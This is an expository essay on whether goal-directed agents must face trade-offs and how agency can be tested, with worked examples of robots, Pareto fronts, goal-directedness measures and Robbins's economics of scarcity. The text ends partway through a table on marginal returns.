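# Trade-offs in goal-directed agents, and whether future intelligences could do without agency

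## What a trade-off is and what the two questions ask

An agent is a system that chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Nearly all accounts of agency include people, and many also include animals, companies and some computer programs. A trade-off is a situation in which no available option is best in every respect that matters, so getting more of one thing means getting less of another. A shopper weighs price against quality, and a doctor weighs a patient's life expectancy against suffering and expense. Agents and trade-offs occur together so regularly that one may seem to produce the other.

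The first question is whether anything that pursues goals must face trade-offs, or whether trade-offs come from the world in which it acts. The second is whether advanced minds, or a whole civilisation, could work without being agents, and whether that would free them from trade-offs. Neither question can be answered until its terms are defined. The claim that agents face trade-offs "by their nature" can mean two different things, and "without agents" can mean three.

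### A robot with two jobs

A robot in an office building has to deliver parcels and map the building in one morning, before its battery runs down. Its actions are the things it can do, such as driving to a room, scanning a wall or waiting. An outcome is how the morning ends, meaning which parcels have arrived and how much of the building has been mapped. Time and battery charge are resources, which are limited and can be used for more than one thing. *Agent Design Space*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a similar robot that has to plan its day so that coffee arrives on time and there are hours left for longer trips and for cleaning a room.

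A goal in its simple form is either met or not met. The same textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preference*, distinguishes achievement goals, which must be true at the end (the parcel is in room 304), from maintenance goals, which must stay true throughout (the robot hurts nobody). The course slides *Decisions under Uncertainty* represent such a goal by assigning 1 to every world that satisfies it and 0 to every other. This scoring ignores partial success, so if the goal is to deliver all twenty parcels, a robot that delivers nineteen scores 0, the same as one that delivers none. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, raised this concern about planning programs. They added that using an arbitrary preference model instead also has a drawback, because the agent then has no explicit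 goals and its choices lose the structure that goals gave them.

The alternative they had in mind is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome one number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a robot, the number might depend on damage, remaining energy, completed goals and elapsed time.

Often an action can end in more than one way. Its expected utility is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

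EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and the same numbers work for the robot. Suppose the robot can take either a ramp, which is slow but reliable and has utility 5, or a goods lift. The lift jams with probability 0.6, for a utility of 0, and otherwise saves an hour, for a utility of 10. The lift's expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the ramp is better. If the outcomes keep the same order but their utilities change to 2 for the jam, 4 for the ramp and 8 for the quick ride, the lift's expected utility is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, and the lift is better. Choosing under uncertainty therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just how they rank.

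### Four plans for one morning

Suppose there is no uncertainty and the robot has four plans to choose from. Each has a score for parcels and a score for the map, and higher is better.

| Plan | Parcels | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver first, map in the time left | 3 | 1 |
| Alternate between the two | 2 | 2 |
| Map first, deliver in the time left | 1 | 3 |
| Do a little of each, then idle | 1 | 1 |

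*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) defines one solution as dominating another if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. All three other plans dominate the idling plan, because alternating is better on both criteria and each of the other two is better on one and ties on the other. No plan dominates any of those three. They make up the Pareto front, named after the Italian economist and engineer Vilfredo Pareto, which is the set of options that cannot be improved on one criterion without loss on another.

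The ideal point combines the best achievable score on each measure, taken separately. Here it is (3,3), with 3 for parcels and 3 for the map. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a language-model interface for problems of this kind, uses the same definition: the maximum of each objective over all feasible solutions. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) calls it the "utopia point" and treats it as generally unattainable. It is unattainable here because no plan on the list scores (3,3).

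For any finite list of options, a trade-off exists exactly when no option reaches the ideal point. If some option reaches it, that option is at least as good as every other on every measure, so choosing it gives up nothing. If none does, the front contains at least two options with different scores, and moving from one to another always improves some measure and worsens another.

Suppose the building's manager unlocks the connecting doors upstairs, so that an ordinary delivery round passes through every unmapped room. A fifth plan becomes available, with a score of (3,3). It dominates the other four, so the front shrinks to that one plan and the trade-off disappears. The building has changed, but the robot's goals, the scores it gives to outcomes and the way it chooses are the same as before. Emmerich and Deutz note that a front may consist of one solution if the objectives do not conflict,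 and that efficiency "is always relative to a set of solutions".

A trade-off depends on both the available options and the measures used to score them. In their example of choosing a car, a BMW dominates a Lincoln limousine on price and speed because it is both cheaper and faster. No other car dominates the Lincoln, so it joins the front if the BMW is removed from the list. It also joins the front if the list stays the same but the buyer starts to care about length, because at eight metres it is the longest car there. Similarly, if mapping stopped counting, the robot in the locked building would deliver first and lose nothing on the remaining measures. The agent, or whoever judges its work, supplies the measures, while the options come from the world.

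A utility function settles a trade-off by weighting the measures. If a point for parcels is worth twice a point for the map, the four original plans score 7, 6, 5 and 3, and the robot delivers first. With equal weights, the three plans on the front tie at 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scoring options with a single number forces comparisons that may have no good answer, such as whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's.

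Whether an agent with a utility function faces a trade-off depends on the measures used. Such an agent has, in one sense, a single measure, and the best option on a single measure always reaches the ideal point, so it faces no trade-off in utility. It still faces one between parcels and maps. The map scores 1 when it could have scored 3, and the weights affected the choice only because no plan offered the best score on both. Claims that an agent is free of trade-offs should therefore state the measures.

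### Costs, conflicts and dilemmas

An option can use up a resource without involving a trade-off. In the unlocked building, the (3,3) plan drains the battery, but if every plan drains it equally, battery use doesn't affect the robot's choice. It becomes one side of a trade-off when another option saves charge and the saving matters. Suppose the idling plan leaves half the charge, and the owner adds a third score for that, 1 for idling and 0 for every other plan. The ideal point moves to (3,3,1). No plan reaches it, and idling, which had no advantage before, is now on the front.

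Whether people speak of a cost or a trade-off also depends on whether they have a common scale for gains and losses. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Computational Limits*, describes a program whose answer improves the longer it computes, while waiting lowers the value of acting. Subtracting the penalty for waiting from the quality of the answer gives a single net value. In the textbook's illustration, this value peaks at about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units the program would have done better to act on its first guess. There is a single best time to stop when judged by net value, but there is still a trade-off between speed and quality when they are measured separately.

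Conflict between agents has the same geometry as conflict between one agent's goals. Suppose two robots with different owners meet at a lift, and the best outcome for each is to go first. If every outcome is scored for both robots, none reaches the ideal point, where each gets its best score. But there is no single chooser whose weights could settle the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if utility measures one individual's preferences, nothing makes 10 for Alice equal to 10 for Bob, because they have no common set of preferences by which to compare the two.

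It is not always clear whether a system is one agent or several. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys what makes it hard to formalise reasoning by agents that are part of their own environment. It treats such an agent as a physical system whose parts can work against each other. If a robot's delivery and mapping modules compete for control of its wheels, an observer could describe this as one agent's trade-off or as a conflict between two smaller agents.

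The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which morality requires each of two acts, the agent can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Socrates's case of the borrowed weapon fails the last condition, because protecting people from a friend who has lost his mind matters more than returning his property promptly. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp guard makes a mother decide which of her two children will live, and the same moral rule requires her to save each child, with equal force. Every dilemma involves a trade-off, because no option satisfies both requirements, but few trade-offs are dilemmas. For example, a robot that alternates between parcels and mapping makes a trade-off without wronging anyone.

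### "By their nature"

The claim that agents face trade-offs by their nature may mean that trade-offs follow from the concept of an agent, so that an agent without them would be a contradiction, like a four-sided triangle. Or it may mean that trade-offs follow from acting in any finite world. An agent without them would then be logically possible, but time, energy and matter would run short wherever an agent could actually exist.

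The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed a test for moral rules that can also be applied to the conceptual claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. We can similarly ask whether there is a possible world in which a system selects its actions for their outcomes and reaches the ideal point every time. A robot that exists only for one morning in the unlocked building does this. It still has five plans to choose from, and it chooses the (3,3) plan because of where that plan leads. So the concept of an agent does not by itself imply trade-offs.

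A defender of the conceptual claim might answer that selecting a plan takes work, and that the time spent comparing five plans could have gone into driving. This is true of every robot anyone will ever build, but it is a fact about physical computers. *Agent Design Space* distinguishes bounded rationality, finding the best action an agent can within its computing limits, from perfect rationality, which ignores those limits. No machine is perfectly rational, but the idea is not contradictory.

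The example is compatible with the finite-world claim as long as the claim isn't that every choice involves a trade-off. The unlocked building and the battery are both finite, yet the robot had no trade-off between parcels and map that morning. Finitude might still guarantee that an agent with enough to do eventually faces a trade-off. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason to expect this, because an agent inside its world has to rely on models that fit within that world. The robot's map has to fit in its memory, and once the memory is full, the robot can only add detail to one floor by removing it from another.

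*The Four Axiomatic Dilemmas*, an essay on a personal website, makes the much bolder claim that any system that maintains order against entropy faces exactly four fundamental trade-offs, whether it is a bacterium, the Roman Empire or a future AI. The essay traces them to thermodynamics, information theory, game theory and control theory. This is a claim about what any physical world imposes, and naming those fields does not establish it. That would require deriving each of the four trade-offs and showing that there are no others.

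Refuting the conceptual claim may help little in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defence attorney who owes confidentiality to her client and candour to the court. By Marcus's test her duties are consistent, because they would never clash in a world where clients did not commit perjury. This doesn't help an attorney whose client has just lied under oath, and the robot behind locked doors is in much the same position.

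### "Without agents"

The phrase can describe a capable component that has no goals, such as a program inside the robot that outputs the probability that a given door is open and does not choose its outputs for their effects. It can also describe a society with no agent at the top. For example, forty robots might share the building, with a fixed rule deciding which robot enters the lift first and no dispatcher planning for the fleet. Or it can mean that there is no agent at any level. In that case, conveyor belts might carry the parcels and fixed cameras might map the building, but nothing there would pick an action because of its outcome.

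An answer for one of these cases does not carry over to the others, because agency can be present at one level of a system and absent at the next. If the door program runs in a loop that reads its probabilities and picks the route most likely to get the parcel delivered, the robot as a whole is an agent, although the program has not changed. The fleet without a dispatcher still consists of forty agents, each with its own locked doors. Even a leaderless fleet of robots built entirely from goal-free programs still contains agents, namely the robots. The exception is the most sweeping case, since a world with no agent at any level has none among its components and none at the top.

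That most sweeping case is also the hardest to establish, because it depends on how strictly agency is defined. *Agent Design Space* counts everything from thermostats to companies as agents. By that standard, a conveyor belt that stops when a sensor detects that it is full might also be an agent, though other tests of agency are stricter.

The absence of agents would not settle what happens to trade-offs either. *Preferences and Utility* describes an agent with no preferences over anything as one for which "it does not matter what the agent does". The belts and cameras have no preferences, so they have no ideal point of their own to fall short of. But the building's owner still cares about parcels and maps. If the belts and cameras share a limited power supply, she may well find that no setting of the controls is best for both.

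## How to tell whether a system is an agent

The idea that an agent chooses its actions for their outcomes is easy to apply to a person but awkward to apply to a thermostat. When the room is cold, the thermostat turns on the heating and the room gets warmer, but it is less clear whether it turns on the heating *because* the room will get warmer. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define that "because" precisely, and their tests give different answers for thermostats.

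We can compare ways of telling whether a system is an agent by applying each to the same thermostat. It is set to 20 °C and controls a unit that can heat or cool. It signals the unit to heat when the temperature is below 20 °C and to cool when it is above.

### Goals as explanations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Under the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. Under the design stance, we rely on what its makers built it to do. Under the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and ask what such an agent would do next. On Dennett's view, we are justified in ascribing goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict it, even if we haven't found hidden desires inside it.

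*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of three systems. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, only maps board positions to moves, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. For a thermostat, "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so the paper places it on a "knife edge" between the two kinds of description.

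They turned this comparison into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a rule that takes the history of inputs and outputs and gives probabilities for the next output. An agent is a utility function plus the assumption that the system usually picks the best action by that function. If both kinds of explanation start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

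A is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, assign to what the system did, and D is the same for the device descriptions. Within each group, shorter descriptions can count for more, with each extra bit of length halving a description's weight.

As an invented example, suppose the best rule and the best goal for the thermostat both fit everything it has done, and each takes 12 bits to write down. If we ignore all other descriptions, A equals D and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.5. If the goal took 9 bits instead, A would be eight times D and the probability would be 8/9, or about 0.89.

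Orseau and his co-authors tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. The possible devices were rules that chose each move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front. There are more than 10^14 deterministic rules of this kind. Goals described some paths better, while rules described others better. A triangle that switched balloons partway could still count as an agent if it switched rarely.

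The result depends a good deal on how the observer weights descriptions. One natural weighting covers every rule a computer could run. That includes a general program that takes any goal and works out the best action, so anyone can redescribe an agent as a device by adding that program, which has a fixed length. A weighting that also penalises computing time makes such redescriptions much less favoured. But it can penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent, because agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time spent planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. This is a reasonable fix, though the modeller still has to choose how heavily to penalise goals relative to devices.

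### What the system would do if its actions had other effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object to this method on two grounds. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, like the thermostat with its two signals, any description of what it does is already so short that a goal cannot shorten it. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so it cannot distinguish an agent trying to stop the water in a pipe from a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block it.

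Under one counterfactual test, an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on three icy squares. The mouse heads left or right from the middle square, and one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter lowers the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, heading right succeeds with probability 0.3. A mouse that is after cheese will start heading left once it learns of the change over repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses experiments like this to work out which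 variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

The experiment for a thermostat is to rewire it so that its signal to heat cools the room. The thermostat keeps sending that signal as the room gets colder, so on this test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The finished program is generally not an agent, because its policy no longer changes, but the training process is. A thermostat that checked each morning which signal warmed the room, and swapped its heating and cooling signals if necessary, would pass the test without its designers.

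### Putting a number on goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, which they thought closer to Dennett's idea. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

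MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ sum over decisions D of ( log π*(D, given what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function, n is the number of options at decision D, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. Each policy π* models how something pursuing U might behave. For every level of expected utility that the system could reach, the set of these models contains the most random policy that reaches it. The set therefore includes models of clumsy agents as well as expert ones, so a system can score for a goal without being good at pursuing it. The first logarithm measures how well the best of these models predicts what the system does, and the second measures how well random guessing does.

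MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that makes one choice, and the same numbers apply to a thermostat that sends one signal. Suppose the room is equally likely to be too cold or too hot, and utility is +1 if the signal moves the temperature towards 20 °C and −1 if it moves it away. Guessing the signal at random scores log(1/2) = −0.69. A working thermostat always sends the right signal, so the best model predicts it perfectly and scores log 1 = 0. MEG is then 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. If a loose contact makes the thermostat send the right signal only 80 per cent of the time, the best model scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, and MEG falls to 0.19. A thermostat stuck on "heat" has an MEG of 0, because it is right only half the time and this utility predicts its signals no better than guessing at random.

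Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score. A system that cannot affect the utility always scores 0, so cutting the wire between the thermostat and the unit lowers the thermostat's score from 0.69 to 0. Swapping the two signals in the unit makes the thermostat worsen things every time, but the score stays at 0.69 because a policy that reliably gets the worst outcome is as predictable as one that gets the best. The researchers mention that a minus sign could mark such cases, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

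The score measures evidence that a system is aiming at a goal, rather than how well it succeeds. In one experiment in a small grid world, researchers widened the goal from one square to four and each time scored a policy that was optimal for that goal. The score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because more policies do well when the goal is wider, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one the researchers had set.

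The choice of variables matters even more. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. The thermostat stuck on "heat" scores 0 for the goal of comfort but 0.69 for the goal of sending the heat signal.

### Four conditions, and a test that nearly everything passes

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009 for living and artificial systems. In the paper's four-part version, an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal or norm, and adjust its actions in pursuit of that goal. The working thermostat plausibly meets all four conditions: it has a casing, its own circuit sends the signals, it keeps the room near 20 °C, and its signals vary with the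 temperature. The thermostat stuck on "heat" fails the last condition, so it is not an agent.

The free-energy account, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts with the boundary and tries to derive much of the rest from it. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston attempts a theory of every "thing" that we can statistically distinguish from other things. The boundary is a Markov blanket, which *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) defines by dividing all states into external, sensory, control and internal ones. The sensory and control states form a blanket if, once we know them, we can learn nothing more about the external states from the internal ones.

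The thermostat has such a blanket. The room is external, the sensor reading is sensory, the signal is the control state, and the circuit between reading and signal is internal. Anyone who already knows the reading and the signal learns nothing more about the room by inspecting the circuit. Friston argues that we can interpret the internal states of a system with a blanket as inferences about the world outside it, so we could interpret the state of the thermostat's circuit as a guess about the room.

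But very many things have a Markov blanket. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) describes a cycle of perception and action in "anything that exists, in virtue of possessing a Markov blanket". If this were enough for agency, everything that persists as a distinct thing would be an agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) examines one version of the idea in a simulation of 128 particles, where a cluster of eight counts as an agent whenever other particles interact with it. The same work criticizes the method for finding a new blanket at every moment without an argument for why two successive blankets belong to the same entity.

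One answer from the free-energy literature is in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), which separates active particles from inert ones, which have no active states and so cannot act on their surroundings. The paper restricts all claims about belief to active particles, because nobody could observe whether an inert thing was making inferences. This is meant to exclude panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. But the restriction doesn't exclude the thermostat, whose signal is an active state, or presumably many things that act on their surroundings in simpler ways. In 2019, Friston said only that his mathematics "allows one to interpret" internal states as inferences. On that reading, a great many things can be described as agents, and a further test is needed to tell which of them are agents.

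### Every verdict rests on a choice

| Test | Verdict on the working thermostat | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Just about an agent | What the observer needs to predict |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Roughly even odds | How the observer prices descriptions |
| Causal test (Kenton and colleagues) | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its designers | Which variables the model includes, and whether it includes the thermostat's origin |
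| Goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | 0.69 out of 0.69 for comfort | Which outcome the utility function is about |
| Four conditions (Abel and colleagues) | An agent, on the usual reading | Four separate choices |
| Markov blanket (Friston) | Has a blanket and an active state | Which states fall on which side |

Abel and colleagues argue that the right-hand column will never be empty. They define a reference frame as a set of four commitments, one for each condition, and argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without making all four.

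They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may belong to the person or to the world the person is exploring. The thermostat's boundary could enclose only the circuit, or also the heating unit, or even the family that chose the setting. Kenton and colleagues accept that the source of an action depends on which causal variables are in the model. A model that leaves out the family makes the thermostat look more like the source of changes in the room than a model that includes them.

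We need a frame to attribute goals to a system, because every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C, and we could say that doing so is its goal. We could also say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that assigns 0 to every outcome fits any behaviour. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple or useful goals.

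The problem is clearest when we ask whether a thermostat adapts. Its signals change with the temperature, so it adapts in one frame, but in another it is a fixed function because its rule for choosing signals never changes. The four conditions, as usually read, require only that the signals change, while the causal test requires that the rule change, which is largely why they disagree about the thermostat.

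The argument is convincing but informal, and Abel and colleagues say they have yet to define a frame precisely. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can still measure it because they have formulas for converting one observer's measurement into another's. Nobody has such a formula for agency. MacDermott and colleagues found an awkward example of frame dependence in the causal test, which requires the modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms". They describe essentially the same mouse with and without those labels, and the test detects an agent only in the labelled version.

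### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness has no objective measure. Some of their counterexamples to MEG are weak. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, so wandering at random works as well as any other strategy and looks the same as pursuing the goal. MEG gives every mouse in that grid a 0. They object that this makes all behaviours equally goal-directed, but on MacDermott and colleagues' reading, a 0 means that the grid provides no evidence either way. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves describe problems of this type as technical and easy to address.

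Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The thermostat's goal could likewise be air at 20 °C, a sensor reading of 20 °C, or the comfort of whoever is in the room. Experiments can separate some of these. If someone holds a candle under the sensor in a cold room, the thermostat sends the signal to cool, which is evidence that its goal is the sensor reading rather than the air temperature. But there are always finer distinctions than anyone has tested. MacDermott and colleagues' paper also includes a theorem that limits what MEG can distinguish. When a system affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. So if the thermostat affects people's comfort only through the air temperature, MEG can never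 show that comfort is its "real" goal.

Systems that respond to each other create a different problem. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, where each can see what the other does. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and what the first expects it to conclude. Standard methods for such cases need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

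Looking inside the system may not help much either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. They infer that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for it to be recognisable inside them. The experiment is small, though, and they acknowledge that the second program may have been the wrong kind of learner. It also used raw weights, whereas the proposal they were criticising uses a model's activations, the values it computes while running.

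The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a score describes the relation between a system and the model used to observe it, which is nearly the same as MacDermott and colleagues' claim that it describes the evidence a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that such measures have practical value, provided that people state the assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

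### Useful without being fundamental

A concept can depend on a frame and still be useful for prediction. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) treats calling something an agent as a form of compression, which researchers choose because it predicts well for their purposes. His first case is the slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food, and finds the next best path when researchers cut the first.

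Hallgren describes how four fields would model it. A control theorist treats each tube of the mould as a feedback loop, where the density ρ of its contents moves towards a target ρ*:

rate of change of ρ = α × (ρ* − ρ) + β × (sum of differences from neighbouring tubes)

Without the second term, this is more or less a thermostat, and control theorists call it minimal agency. A developmental biologist sees goal-directed behaviour spread across many parts of the mould. A computer scientist sees a distributed algorithm without "true" agency, and a cognitive scientist would probably say the mould has no agency at all, because it has no working memory and no representation of its goal.

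These disputes are partly about a word, but the models also make different predictions. The cognitive scientist's model implies that the mould will not improve with experience or carry anything over from one maze to another. The biologist's model implies that it will respond flexibly to disturbances it has never met. Experiments can check both, and Hallgren reports that different predictions hold in different contexts. A frame that keeps predicting badly is therefore a poor choice, even if it is logically allowed. This is a reason to resist Abel and colleagues' description of the choice of frame as "arbitrary", and they themselves raise the possibility of choosing frames by predictive power.

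A related dispute is whether agency is a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is divided up and not just our interests. The sceptical view borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that personal identity is a summary of other facts, such as continuity of memory, and that the summary can fail in unusual cases. Calling a system an agent may likewise summarise facts about its boundary, its model of itself and how it processes information. This summary works well for humans, who are alike in these respects, but could mislead when we apply it to an AI. Sceptics worry most that the idea of a "real" agent contains a hidden ideal of pursuing one goal perfectly. People who accept that ideal start to see humans and animals as failed attempts at it, and to expect advanced machines to grow into it.

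One reply is that the standard is too high. If natural kinds are just the categories that are useful in good science, a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, then agency qualifies as much as many biological concepts do. Evolution is another reason to expect agency to recur, since organisms that can sense and move do better if they use their senses to guide their movement. Defenders also point out that perfect pursuit of a utility function is an idea from the theory of rationality, and that most claims about agents don't depend on it.

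The sceptics are right that real systems fall short of ideal agency, but for present purposes the concept is still usable, as its defenders argue, because none of the tests above requires a system to pursue its goal perfectly. MEG can even be applied to the thermostat with the loose contact. Showing that a system is an agent doesn't show that everything true of human agents is true of it, however, because a system can pass one test and fail another.

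### Consequences for the two questions

None of these tests involves trade-offs. The robot in the unlocked building, for example, had five plans and chose the one that was best for both parcels and mapping. If its utility is the sum of the two scores, that plan is uniquely best and the robot's MEG is log 5 = 1.61, the maximum for five options. In the locked building, with parcels counting double, one of its four plans is uniquely best, so its MEG is log 4 = 1.39. The difference between the figures comes from the number of plans, not the trade-off. The robot also passes the causal test if it would choose a different plan after learning that the doors were locked. So the earlier conclusion, that the concept of an agent does not imply trade-offs, does not depend on a loose definition.

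Most of the tests do require choice, in the thin sense that the system could have produced some other output and the outcome would have been different. The limits involved are mainly the observer's. We use the intentional stance on a go program because working out its moves from physics would take far too long. The free-energy account is a partial exception, because it describes things that maintain themselves in a steady state away from equilibrium, which requires a continuing supply of energy. But needing energy doesn't by itself create a trade-off, as the robot's battery showed.

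The second question, whether future intelligences could do without agency, depends more on the choice of test. If having a Markov blanket and acting on the world were enough for agency, every mind that did anything would be an agent by definition. The stricter tests leave the question open, but they can give different results for the same mind. For example, a simplified version of the robot's program for estimating whether a door is open might output only "open" or "closed". If both outputs are equally likely and the program is always right, its MEG is 0.69 for being right and 0 for the door being open, since its output doesn't move the door. But on the causal test the finished program is not an agent, because it would go on reporting as before if people began locking every door it reported as open.

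The claim "This mind is not an agent" therefore becomes specific enough for an experiment to refute once the speaker says where the mind ends, which outcomes are in question and whether its training counts as part of it. The door program does not pass the causal test, but the robot that uses it to choose a route does if it would go another way on learning that a corridor no longer led to room 304. The training process also passes if a different scoring rule would have led it to produce a different program.

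## Dividing a limited resource in pursuit of one goal

The office robot had to deliver parcels and map a building, and the two jobs competed for its time that morning. A robot with only one job has a similar problem. Suppose its owner rebuilds it only to find water leaks, with ten units of money to spend on parts. Microphones let it hear leaks from a distance, and motors move it around the building. The owner wants both only because they help find leaks, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

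### What makes a choice economic

Economists were studying this kind of choice long before anyone could build such a robot. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) argued that economics is about how people use scarce means. He rejected the common view that it is about the causes of material welfare, because a theory of wages has to cover the members of an orchestra as well as sewage collectors, and music has little to do with material welfare.

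Robbins's simplest case is a man living alone who divides his time between producing income and enjoying leisure. The man wants both, doesn't have enough of either, and can spend an hour on one or the other, so he has to choose. Robbins gave only those conditions in the first edition, but in the second, published in 1935, he added that the man's ends must also differ in importance.

Suppose Robinson Crusoe has a small stock of wood and wants it only for a fire of a certain size. Robbins calls Crusoe's problem purely technical, because all he needs to know is how to make fires. If Crusoe also wants a fence, he has to decide how much wood to burn, and knowing how to make fires and fences won't settle that.

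A person with two goals can achieve both if they have enough time and means. Robbins gives air as an example of a "free" good, since breathing it doesn't normally leave less for anything else. He thought creatures might exist whose goals were so limited that every good was free to them.

Means may also be scarce but have only one use. Manna from heaven was like this if people could neither exchange it nor keep it for later. Keeping it matters because Robbins counts using the same thing for the same kind of end at a different time as an alternative use. Battery charge therefore has alternative uses even for a robot with one job. If the robot searches the ground floor at nine, it may not have enough charge to search the third floor at eleven.

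The condition Robbins added in 1935, that the ends differ in importance, isn't necessary for a trade-off to exist. He compares someone with two equally important ends, and the means for only one, to the ass in the fable, paralysed between two equally attractive bundles of hay. Equal importance removes the reason for preferring one bundle, but the ass still faces a trade-off because it can't have both. It could pick one at random and do better than starving. Robbins says he left the condition out of the first edition because it might seem an unnecessary refinement.

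### Subgoals as ends

A robot that only looks for leaks still meets the condition of having several ends, because its subgoals of hearing well and reaching every room count as ends in Robbins's sense. Some economists said that people have just one end, maximum satisfaction, and Robbins replied in a footnote that he meant the nearer ends that lead to it. If we score designs on both subgoals, spending everything on microphones gives the best hearing and spending everything on motors gives the best reach. No design has both, so there is a trade-off by the definition used so far.

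The American economist Frank Knight saw a difficulty here, which Kirzner sets out in *The Economic Point of View*. If we can rank several ends, there must be some common measure by which we compare them. We could then treat that measure as the single end, and the economic problem would become a technical one again. Crusoe could say that he wants only a comfortable winter and ask how to get the most comfort out of his wood.

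Knight is right that we can always redescribe the problem this way, but doing so doesn't give Crusoe any more wood. As with parcels and maps, a builder who combines hearing and reach into a single score still has to trade one off against the other to work out which design finds the most leaks.

### Equal marginal returns

Suppose the builder puts x units into microphones and y into motors. The number of leaks the robot can find in a month is

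V = 4√x + 2√y, where x + y = 10

A robot without motors still hears some leaks from where it stands, and one without microphones will find a few by driving through puddles. The square roots give diminishing returns. The first unit of microphones lets the robot find 4 more leaks, but the second adds only about 1.7.

The marginal return on a part is the extra value per unit from spending slightly more on it. Here it is the derivative of that part's term, which is 2/√x for microphones and 1/√y for motors.

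| Microphones | Motors | Leaks found | Marginal return, microphones | Marginal return, motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 13.4 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.6 | 0.63 | No upper limit |
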